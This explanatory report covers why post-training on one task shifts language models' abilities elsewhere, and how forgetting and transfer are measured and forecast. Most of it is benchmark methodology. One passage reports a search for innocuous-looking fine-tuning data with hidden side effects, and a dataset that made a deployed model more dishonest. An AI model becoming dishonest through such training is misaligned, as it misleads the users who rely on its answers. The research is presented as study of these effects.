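# Why post-training on one task changes language models unpredictably on others, and how to measure and forecast it

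## What post-training is and why its side effects are hard to foresee

In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on 817 mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 81.3% on a separate mathematics test, but fell by 9.8 points on engineering questions and by only 0.19 points on law questions.

Losses like these are a common by-product of adapting a language model to a task, and the subject matter gives little hint of where they will fall. A language model is a neural network whose adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters, turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining sets those weights by having the network predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. For a text $x_1,\dots,x_T$ it minimises the loss

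$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next.

A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Post-training is any training after pretraining that adapts the model to tasks, preferences or behaviours. It can take much less compute than pretraining. By Lambert's figures, the Chinese developer DeepSeek spent about 147,000 GPU-hours on the reinforcement learning for its R1 model, against 2.8 million on pretraining the base model. Post-training's share of compute has grown since, and some recipes now involve several models.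 Developers of several 2026 models first fine-tuned one general model, then trained specialist versions of it in one domain each (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra), and finally trained a single model to match the specialists on text that the single model generates. Any of these training runs can have side effects, and users see only the combined result.

### The two main methods

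Most recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. The loss is the pretraining loss again, except that it counts only the tokens of the answer $y$ and treats the prompt $x$ as context:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The answers may come from people or another model. SFT raises the probability of each token in them, even if the model would never have written it.

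Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own sampled answers, weighted by a reward. Text that a model samples from itself is on-policy data, though Lambert notes that many researchers use the term loosely, for text from a slightly earlier version of the same model. The reward $r(x,y)$ might be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, or a score from a second network that has learned human preferences. A standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

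$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

This objective favors higher reward but penalizes drift from a reference model, normally a copy saved before RL began. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and some developers set it to zero.

The price is in units of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

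$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

Suppose a model answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability before training, so $P = (0.5, 0.5)$, and answers "yes" nine times in ten afterwards, so $Q = (0.9, 0.1)$. With natural logarithms, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = 0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) \approx 0.37$. As the trained model's probability of "no" approaches zero, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ grows without limit, while $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

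Lambert rewrites both training methods in these terms. SFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\|p_\theta)$, the divergence from the training answers to the model. RL with the penalty minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|p^*)$, where the target $p^*$ is the reference model with its answers reweighted by reward:

$$p^*(y\mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the target solves it about 65% of the time. Any answer with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the target. SFT's target is whatever the dataset contains, so it isn't tied to the reference model.

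DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used RL algorithm. For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ answers, and each answer gets an advantage, its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

With eight answers of which two are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group offers nothing to learn from. The model then changes its weights to increase

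$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|p_{\text{ref}})\Big],$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ now, divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Good answers become likelier and bad ones less likely. The clipping removes the incentive to push any ratio much beyond $1\pm\varepsilon$ on one batch of samples.

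Either method can update every weight or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$.

### Transfer, forgetting and shared weights

Transfer is the change in performance on a domain outside the training data, positive if the model improves and negative if it gets worse. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. The idea goes back to McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, who taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, and then the 17 that involve a two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the new ones, to 1% after five more, and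 to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn two conflicting word lists in succession also forget the first list, but gradually.

French traces the collapse to the single set of weights that stores everything the network has learned, which is also what lets it generalise. The reason takes one line of calculus. A training step moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ (the learning rate) down the gradient of the loss on a training example. To first order, the loss on some other example changes by

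$$\Delta \ell_{\text{other}} \approx -\eta\; \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{other}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{train}}.$$

The other example improves if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and gets worse if they oppose each other. In a network with separate weights for every task, the product would always be zero, so there would be no side effects and no positive transfer.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits this influence into three factors. For a single predicted token, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the formula as

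$$\Delta \log p(y\mid x') \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y).$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between what the model predicts on the training example $x$ and the answer it should give, and this gap drives the change in the weights. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similar $x$ and the other example $x'$ are to the network, meaning how much the same weights affect its outputs on both. $\mathcal{A}$ converts the resulting change in raw scores into a change in log-probabilities. French's 1993 workshop report, *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, had reached a similar result by experiment. It found the worst forgetting where internal representations overlap heavily and the output error is large, which correspond roughly to $\mathcal{K}$ and $\mathcal{G}$. The addition sums fit this description, since "1 + 3" and "2 + 3" look alike to a network but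 need different answers.

Unlike that network, a large language model is pretrained before it is fine-tuned. French cites experiments in which catastrophic interference disappeared once networks had pretrained on random samples from a regular, structured domain. Pretraining may be part of why fine-tuning tends to lower a modern model's scores by some points in some subjects, rather than erasing everything it learned, as happened with the addition network.

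The pattern is still hard to predict. The formula covers a single step, but a run takes many, and each step changes the gradients for the next. Similarity in $\mathcal{K}$ depends on the network and may not match the similarity a person sees between two subjects. Even a perfect measure of overlap would give only the size of an influence, not its sign, because whether overlapping examples help or harm each other depends on whether their answers agree. Benchmark scores are also only indirectly related to the log-probability of one token. In the mathematics case, the similarity between the model's representations of the training problems and of each test subject had a correlation of only 0.11 with the changes in score.

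People who read the training data do not do much better. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine-learning researchers examples from 64 fine-tuning datasets and asked which behaviour each would induce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, against 50% for guessing. A frontier language model given the same datasets scored 86%, so the text contained a good deal of information that the researchers missed. The datasets came largely from an automated search for data that looks ordinary but has unexpected effects, so the 63% figure probably underestimates how well researchers would do on everyday training data. Such cases also arise without a search. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which was found after the model's release to have made it more dishonest.

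### Representations, features and correlations

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it encodes its input as a vector of activations, a list of a few thousand numbers called the representation. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer reads from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its own output back to it. Researchers usually take measurements from the residual stream because everything one layer passes to the next goes through it.

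Single numbers in the residual stream seldom correspond to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to rewrite the vector in more readable terms. It encodes a representation $z$ as a much longer list $h$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and then decodes that list back into an approximation $\hat z$:

$$h = \text{TopK}(W_e z + b_e), \qquad \hat z = W_d h + b_d.$$

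TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|\hat z - z\|^2$. In another common version, which Zhang and colleagues used, the encoder zeroes only the negative entries, and a penalty on the total activation keeps most entries at zero. Their autoencoder for the 7-billion-parameter model had 28,672 entries. Each entry is a feature, ideally active for one recognisable concept such as a kind of algebraic step. How often real features meet that ideal has to be measured, and methods that rely on it are uncertain for the same reason.

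In-context learning exposes a model to a task without training it. The user puts worked examples in the prompt, and the model uses them to answer a new question while its weights stay fixed. The examples still change the model's representations, so a researcher can compare its activations with and without the examples and use the difference as a rough estimate of what fine-tuning on them would do.

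Most studies grade such previews by correlation. The Pearson correlation between forecasts $a_i$ and outcomes $b_i$ is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}},$$

which runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it asks only for the right order. If four domains have forecast losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and actual losses of 1, 2, 3 and 40, Spearman is a perfect 1 and Pearson is 0.80. Both ignore scale. Forecasts that are all a third of the true loss still correlate perfectly with it, which is a serious gap for anyone who has to decide whether a loss is tolerable.

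### What changed, why, and whether anyone could have known

Studies of post-training often conflate three questions that need different evidence: what changed in the model, why it changed, and whether someone could have forecast the change.

Researchers find out what post-training changed by taking the same measurements on the model before and after. They measure abilities with test scores and representations with probes, which are simple tests or classifiers that check what information a representation holds. The two can show different changes. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that left out some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output, but their representations of those rules stayed nearly intact for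 far longer.

Comparing a model before and after training isn't enough to establish what caused a change, because many things change together during training. The useful evidence comes from changing one part of the training run and holding the rest fixed. Luo and colleagues attributed the slow decay of representations to accumulated noise in the weight updates. When they varied the learning rate, the time to decay scaled with its inverse square, as expected if noise were the cause. When they added a term that pulled the weights toward their pretrained values, the decay came later or not at all. If they had only observed the weights drifting while the representations decayed, the drift might not have been the cause.

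A forecast must be made before the training run and checked against the result afterwards. Measures that need the trained model therefore can't be used, however well they track the losses. A forecast doesn't need a correct explanation behind it. The language model that scored 86% for Ye and colleagues worked from the text of the datasets alone. A forecast can also get the direction of a change right and its size wrong. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tested a method for predicting unintended behaviours before fine-tuning. In one task with a 32-billion-parameter model, the method predicted that the behaviour would appear in 23.2% of responses, while screening the data by keyword or by meaning predicted that it would appear in none. The actual rate after training was 63.4%. The forecast would have been a useful warning for a developer deciding whether to look more closely, but a developer prepared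 to accept a rate of 30% would have approved the run.

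## How to score gains and losses across domains

Judging whether a loss is tolerable, or whether a forecast of it was accurate, requires measuring the loss. The result depends on the comparison model, the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) used for each domain, the unit of change, and the number of repeated runs. Any of these choices can hide a loss or make one look like a gain.

### A controlled comparison

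Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) published enough scores in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* to show what each choice does. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained two copies with SFT on solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, after filtering out those with wrong final answers. One copy learned from solutions written in the larger model's "think" mode, which reasons at length before answering, and the other from solutions written in its "no-think" mode. They trained the third copy with RL, using GRPO and rewarding correct final answers.

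Huan and colleagues then measured accuracy, in percent, on twelve benchmarks in three groups:

| Benchmark | Tests | Base | SFT (think) | SFT (no-think) | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | | | |
| AIME 2024 | competition problems | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | competition problems | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | mixed problems | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
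| OlympiadBench | olympiad problems | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| **Other reasoning** | | | | | |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | coding | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| **Non-reasoning** | | | | | |
| CoQA | conversation about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
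| MC-TACO | common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | following explicit instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | spotting made-up content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The RL model beat the base model on all twelve benchmarks. Both SFT models scored below the base model on all four non-reasoning benchmarks, and also on coding, healthcare questions and, surprisingly, olympiad mathematics. Huan and colleagues conclude that RL on mathematics transfers well while SFT often causes forgetting. They also found that SFT changed the model's representations and token probabilities more than RL did.

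The SFT and RL runs used the same base model and problems, but the SFT runs had a learning rate 50 times that of the RL run, and their training text came from another model. The scores therefore can't show whether the training method, the learning rate or the source of the text caused the losses.

### The baseline

The natural baseline for measuring a training run's effect is the model just before that run. Even this baseline can mislead when someone compares runs that started from different models.

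Huan and colleagues also scored more than 20 published reasoning models against the models they started from. Two of these, OpenThinker2-7B and SimpleRL-7B, have almost the same IFEval score, 47.7% and 48.4%, but the first counts as a loss of 32.3 points and the second as a gain of 1.0. OpenThinker2-7B started from an instruction-tuned model (one already post-trained to follow instructions) that scored 80.0%. SimpleRL-7B started from the base version of the same model, which scored 47.4%. In the survey's comparison of methods, every RL model started from a base model, while seven of the nine SFT models started from an instruction-tuned one and so had more to lose. Part of RL's apparent advantage in the survey may therefore come from the starting points, a problem the controlled experiment doesn't have.

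Someone choosing a model to deploy needs a different baseline, the best model already available. The official instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B averages about 70% on the four non-reasoning benchmarks in no-think mode. The RL model averages 53.2%, so it would be a poor replacement for the official one even though it beats the base model by 7.6 points.

### The benchmarks that stand for a domain

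A domain score is an average over the tests chosen for that domain, so it depends on which tests are included. If OlympiadBench had been the only mathematics test, both SFT runs would have appeared to fail at the subject they trained on, whereas with AIME 2024 alone, the think model's mathematics score would have quadrupled.

Groups can also leave out the abilities that decline most. *CapTrack* (2026) studied models post-trained for legal and medical work and found the largest losses in robustness and default behaviours, which tests of general knowledge barely measure.

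Averaging score changes within a group lets gains cancel out losses. *InstructReplay* (2026) avoids this by counting gains as zero before averaging the declines across five benchmarks, and it also reports the largest decline. Suppose five scores change by +6, +4, 0, −2 and −8 points. The plain average is zero, the average decline is 2 points and the largest decline is 8. But with gains counted as zero, noise affects the average only when it lowers a score, so even an unchanged model will show a small average decline.

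### Points or percentages

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with a Transferability Index. Let $s_b$ be the score on benchmark $b$ before training and $t_b$ the score afterwards. For a group $g$ of $n_g$ benchmarks, the index first takes the mean relative gain,

$$m_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b\in g}\left(\frac{t_b}{s_b}-1\right),$$

and then divides it by the same mean for mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_g = 100\,\frac{m_g}{m_{\text{math}}}.$$

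The think model's relative changes in mathematics were 300%, 298%, 41% and −10%, averaging 157%. Its relative changes on the non-reasoning benchmarks were −83%, −44%, −39% and −94%, averaging −65%. Dividing the second average by the first gives an index of −41%. The no-think model's averages are 18% and −45%, so its index is −250%.

The no-think model lost less than the other model, 16.6 points on average against 24.5, but its index was six times worse because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, which was small. The index measures how much a model lost elsewhere for each unit it gained in mathematics, which is useful to know but isn't a measure of total damage. A run that barely improved mathematics can have an index of almost any size. A run that harmed both mathematics and everything else would get a positive index, just as a run that improved both would.

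Relative gains bring a second distortion, because they give most weight to the benchmarks where the base model did worst. The think model's rise on ACPBench from 10.7% to 68.6% is a relative gain of 541%. Its other three changes in that group were +31%, −26% and −7%. With ACPBench the index for other reasoning is 86%, and without it the index is about zero. The following figures all come from the individual scores:

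| | SFT (think) | SFT (no-think) | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, change in points | +22.1 | +4.6 | +26.2 |
| Other reasoning, change in points | +15.2 | +14.0 | +20.8 |
| Non-reasoning, change in points | −24.5 | −16.6 | +7.6 |
| Index, other reasoning | +86% | +742% | +84% |
| Same, without ACPBench | −0.5% | −25% | +15% |
| Index, non-reasoning | −41% | −250% | +29% |

A few of these values differ from the published ones. For other reasoning, Huan and colleagues report an index of 68.6 for the think model, which is actually its ACPBench score, and 79.6 for the RL model. They also report the RL model's average on other reasoning as 60.0, but its four scores average 51.0.

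The RL model's positive index on non-reasoning tasks also comes mostly from one benchmark. Its CoQA score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, which accounts for 88% of the total, and without CoQA the index falls from 29% to about 5%. The RL model still ranks above both SFT models in every version of the calculation, but the measured size of the transfer depends on which version is used.

Changes in points are harder to distort, but the starting score limits how large a loss can be. A model that starts at 10% on CoQA can lose at most 10 points there, even if its score falls to zero. The safest report gives the before and after scores for each benchmark first, then any index.

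### How many runs

Each AIME has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. For a model that gets about half of them right, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 9 points, compared with about 2 points on a 500-question test. The two AIME tests account for 95% of the think model's relative gain in mathematics, so the denominator of its index depends largely on 60 questions.

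Huan and colleagues averaged AIME scores over ten sampled answers per question, which reduces the noise from sampling but not the noise from having so few questions. On six other benchmarks, including IFEval and ACPBench, they used one answer per question. They report one training run per recipe. A fall of more than 30 points on HaluEval is far too large to be noise in the test, but the RL model's 0.8-point gain on IFEval could easily be noise.

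Repeating the training with new random seeds shows whether a loss comes from the training recipe or is specific to one run. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways to summarize the worst loss across runs. The first averages each ability's loss over the runs and then takes the worst average. The second takes the worst loss within each run and then averages those. Suppose one run loses 10 points in law and nothing in medicine, and another does the reverse. The first summary gives a worst loss of 5 points, while the second gives 10. The second is closer to the actual risk because a developer will release only one of those models, and each lost 10 points in one domain.

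### When a gain is only a change of format

A base model can score badly because it can't answer the questions or because the grading program can't find its answers. In most evaluations, the model writes out its reasoning, and a program called an answer extractor searches the text for the final answer.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) tested how much the choice of answer extractor affects measured gains on 500 multiple-choice science questions. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, often ended with a sentence such as "The correct answer is B". After RL on mathematics, the model more often put the letter in a box, the usual format for final answers in mathematics training. On the same outputs, the measured gain from RL was 30.6 points with an extractor that reads only boxes, 9.8 points with one that reads either form, and 1.0 point with one that also picks up letters elsewhere in the text.

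Lyu compared four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. When the same flexible extractor was used to read both models' outputs, 82% of the gain measured with public extractors disappeared. The figure was only 2% (95% interval −19% to 20%) for a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, whose base model already boxed its answers when asked. Format can therefore explain most of a gain or almost none of it. Rescoring saved outputs with a second extractor can show which, without any new training.

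The scores from Huan and colleagues show signs of the same problem. The base model scored 10.7% on ACPBench, which is below chance for any multiple-choice test with fewer than ten options. All three trained models scored between 65% and 70%, regardless of how they were trained. Such a large, uniform jump suggests that the base model often failed to give a readable answer, and that little of the gain came from better planning skills.

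Losses can also be artefacts. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell factual content from made-up content, so guessing should score around 50%. The SFT models scored 2.3% and 3.3%, which is hard to explain unless most of their answers were missing or in the wrong form. In one of Huan and colleagues' examples, an SFT model asked for a resignation email produced more than 3,000 tokens of repetitive deliberation about the request. A user would rightly call that model worse, but the HaluEval scores are weak evidence of whether the SFT models can still recognise a false statement.

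Base models are especially easy to misjudge because pretraining rewards plausible text, whether or not it is correct. *Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes a base model that gave a wrong option and then explained why it was wrong, as a textbook might. An extractor that stops at the first letter would record a mistake. In *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) checked seven widely read RL papers and found that most of them reported base-model scores well below those in official or standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the model after RL scored below the correctly measured base model.

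The token limit has a similar effect, because an answer that a model never reaches counts as wrong. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 RL models with the reasoning models they started from, on physics and mathematics. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from changes in how often the models finished in time. On the problems where RL had helped most at 4,000 tokens, raising the limit to 64,000 lifted the starting models' score from 44% to 80%, above the RL models' 68% at 4,000. Training can also lengthen answers. One RL model finished 65% of its answers within 2,000 tokens, against 98% for its base model, so a short limit would have made it look as if it had forgotten something.

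Before testing, Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave every model, including the base model, a short course of RL on the benchmark itself. The training used one question with its answer, then the remaining questions without answers, and rewarded the model for agreeing with its own majority vote. Fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model had scored an average of 27 points above their base model, but after this training the gap almost disappeared. Models trained on the reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel take the smaller gap as evidence that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task. The gap may also have shrunk because the added RL, which used mathematics problems, taught the base model some of what the fine-tuned versions had already learned.

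### Counting question by question

An average score can stay the same while individual answers change, even with a fair baseline and a good extractor. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that this matters most for knowledge, because remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They ask a model the same questions before and after training, then measure forgetting, $F$, as the share of all questions whose answers go from right to wrong, and backward transfer, $BT$, as the share whose answers go from wrong to right.

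Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly both before and after training, but 15 of its right answers have become wrong and 15 of its wrong answers have become right. Its accuracy is unchanged, while $F$ and $BT$ are both 15%. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* divides the losses by the number of initially correct answers instead of the total number of questions, which gives a loss of 15 out of 60, or 25%.

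Some of those changes are lucky guesses coming and going. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. If its accuracy is $\bar a$, then for every $k-1$ wrong guesses there should be one lucky one, so lucky guesses make up a share $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$ of all questions. A lucky guess before training turns into an error afterwards with probability $1-\bar a^{\text{post}}$, so the expected forgetting from chance alone is

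$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}\big).$$

In the example this is $(0.4/3)\times 0.4 \approx 5.3\%$, and subtracting it leaves 9.7% for both forgetting and backward transfer. Only 46.7% of the model's initial answers can have been correct without guessing (60% minus 13.3% of lucky guesses), so it lost about a fifth of those.

Real models behave like this too. Further pretraining on code hardly changed the share of logic questions that Qwen2.5-7B truly knew, which went from 52.5% to 51.9%. Corrected forgetting on those questions was 9.5%, and backward transfer was 9.7%.

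Harmon and colleagues applied the method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Their corrected totals differ by stage:

| Training stage | Models | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0% | 4.2–6.2% |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B | 6.7–8.5% | 8.2–11.0% |
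| Reasoning training from a base model | QwQ-32B and three R1 distillations | 5.4–9.3% | 10.0–15.4% |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 and LIMO, 7B to 32B | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Same, much data | seven models, 7B to 32B | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

Most stages caused low to moderate forgetting, less than much of the earlier literature on sequential training suggested. After further pretraining on a speciality, models lost more than they gained in other domains. After instruction tuning or reasoning training from a base model, they gained more than they lost, especially in mathematics, where reasoning training corrected between 22% and 35% of all answers. That row of the table does not include Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which also started from a base model. It forgot 21.4%, largely because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random multilingual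 text.

Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results when instruction-tuned models were trained further on large datasets. OpenMath2, with 8 billion parameters, showed 28.8% forgetting, while INTELLECT-2, with 32 billion, barely changed. They report that forgetting tends to be lower in larger models. The s1.1 models show this clearly, with forgetting falling from 7.7% to 5.3% to 3.9% as size increases, but the four coding models show no steady trend.

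The heaviest losses were often in a group labelled "culture", with 12% to 17% forgetting after instruction tuning of Qwen2.5. The group has only two tasks, sports understanding and movie recommendation, so its scores are weak evidence about culture in general.

Answer format also affects question-level counts. Harmon and colleagues gave base models worked examples to demonstrate the required format. When they left the examples out, the coding models appeared to forget far more, often because the answer was inside a block of code. Some models trained heavily on code also replied with a number instead of the required letter.

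Random sampling also changes scores. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, and a model that gets a question right 70% of the time will go from right to wrong in 21% of pairs of attempts, even with no training in between. Their correction covers blind guessing but not this inconsistency. Running the untrained-on baseline twice would measure it directly. INTELLECT-2 had 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer, which suggests that the effect is small for a strong model, though smaller models are probably less consistent.

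The two counts also show whether a net loss could be chance. McNemar's test, which *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) used to compare models' compliance with the same instructions under different conditions, looks only at the questions whose result changed. With $b$ changes from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, it computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

Suppose accuracy on 500 questions falls by 4 points. If 45 answers became wrong and 25 became right, $\chi^2$ is 5.2, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. If 120 became wrong and 100 became right, accuracy still falls by 4 points, but $\chi^2$ is 1.6 and the probability is about 20%. The test applies only to this trained model, so it doesn't show whether a second run of the same recipe would lose the same questions, or any at all.

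## Which domains gain and which lose in experiments

In most experiments, a domain's similarity in topic to the training data only weakly predicts whether fine-tuning will raise, lower or leave unchanged a model's score on it. To measure these effects, researchers train several copies of one model, each on a different domain, and score every copy on every domain. The scores form a transfer matrix, with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. Researchers have built such matrices for RL, SFT and harmful behaviour.

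### Reinforcement learning

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, ran RL on pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each single-domain run used 3,000 problems from one of six areas: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (working out a piece of code's output or input). A further run mixed all 18,000 problems.

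Performance on mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains, while performance on logic, simulation and tables improved mainly after training on the same domain. The pattern was much the same for both model sizes. Predictions based on topic similarity would have missed much of it. For example, simulation problems consist of code, but training on code did little to improve performance on them.

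Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already covered mathematics, code and science heavily, so RL on almost any reasoning problem could bring that knowledge out. They didn't measure how much of each domain the pretraining data contained, and differences in test difficulty could explain much of the pattern. Training on other domains readily raised scores on easier mathematics and coding tests, but raised them much less on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. It barely raised scores on the tests where the base model did worst, such as the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI.

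The published heat map is also easy to misread because its colours compare the runs on each test separately. The coldest cell marks the smallest gain on that test, which isn't necessarily a loss. Cheng and colleagues also kept the checkpoint from each run with the best average across all the tests, which would tend to hide any forgetting.

In another experiment, they changed only the difficulty of the training problems. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on either a full set of mathematics problems or a subset of mostly hard ones. The hard subset raised the best AIME 2024 score from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered the best score on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, from 82.3% to 73.1%. On two tests about tables, one score fell by 3.0 points and the other rose by 3.5. With at most 200 questions per test, changes this small could be noise. The coding loss is less likely to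 be noise, because accuracy collapsed partway through the run and the table reports only the best score from before or after the collapse.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found less transfer. They first compared 18 published RL models with the models those were trained from. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive" reasoning, which includes medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by an average of 3.19 points elsewhere.

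Individual results varied widely around those averages. Eight of the 18 models lost accuracy in their own training domain. Two coding models gained 30.1 and 25.0 points in coding, and without them the in-domain average would be −0.2. These two models came from the same family and had 7 and 14 billion parameters, but outside coding the smaller one lost 23.3 points while the larger gained 24.3. Both had started from pretrained models, so changes in answer format may explain part of these swings.

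A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence. Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with the same RL settings, each on 40,000 problems from one domain:

| Trained on | Mathematics tests | Code tests | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | gain | gain | loss |
| Code | weaker transfer than from mathematics to code | gain | loss |
| Knowledge | gain | little change | loss |

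The strangest result is in the last row, where training on knowledge-intensive problems improved mathematics scores but lowered scores on the knowledge benchmarks themselves. The reward rose during training, so the model did learn something from those problems. "Knowledge" is probably too loose a category to count as one domain. One published model in the survey, trained on finance, fell from 64.2% to 48.4% at checking statements against tables.

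Hu and colleagues explain transfer by the pattern of reasoning that a domain requires. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 benchmark problems and used another model to label each step of its reasoning, for example as planning, execution or verification. They then compared the mix of steps in each pair of domains with the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergences in both directions:

$$J(P,Q) = \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P).$$

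$J$ was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 for mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 for code and knowledge. That ranking fits the good transfer from mathematics to code and the loss from code to knowledge. But $J$ is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why knowledge training helped mathematics while mathematics training hurt knowledge. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning includes the elements of structured reasoning, but their experiments don't test this directly.

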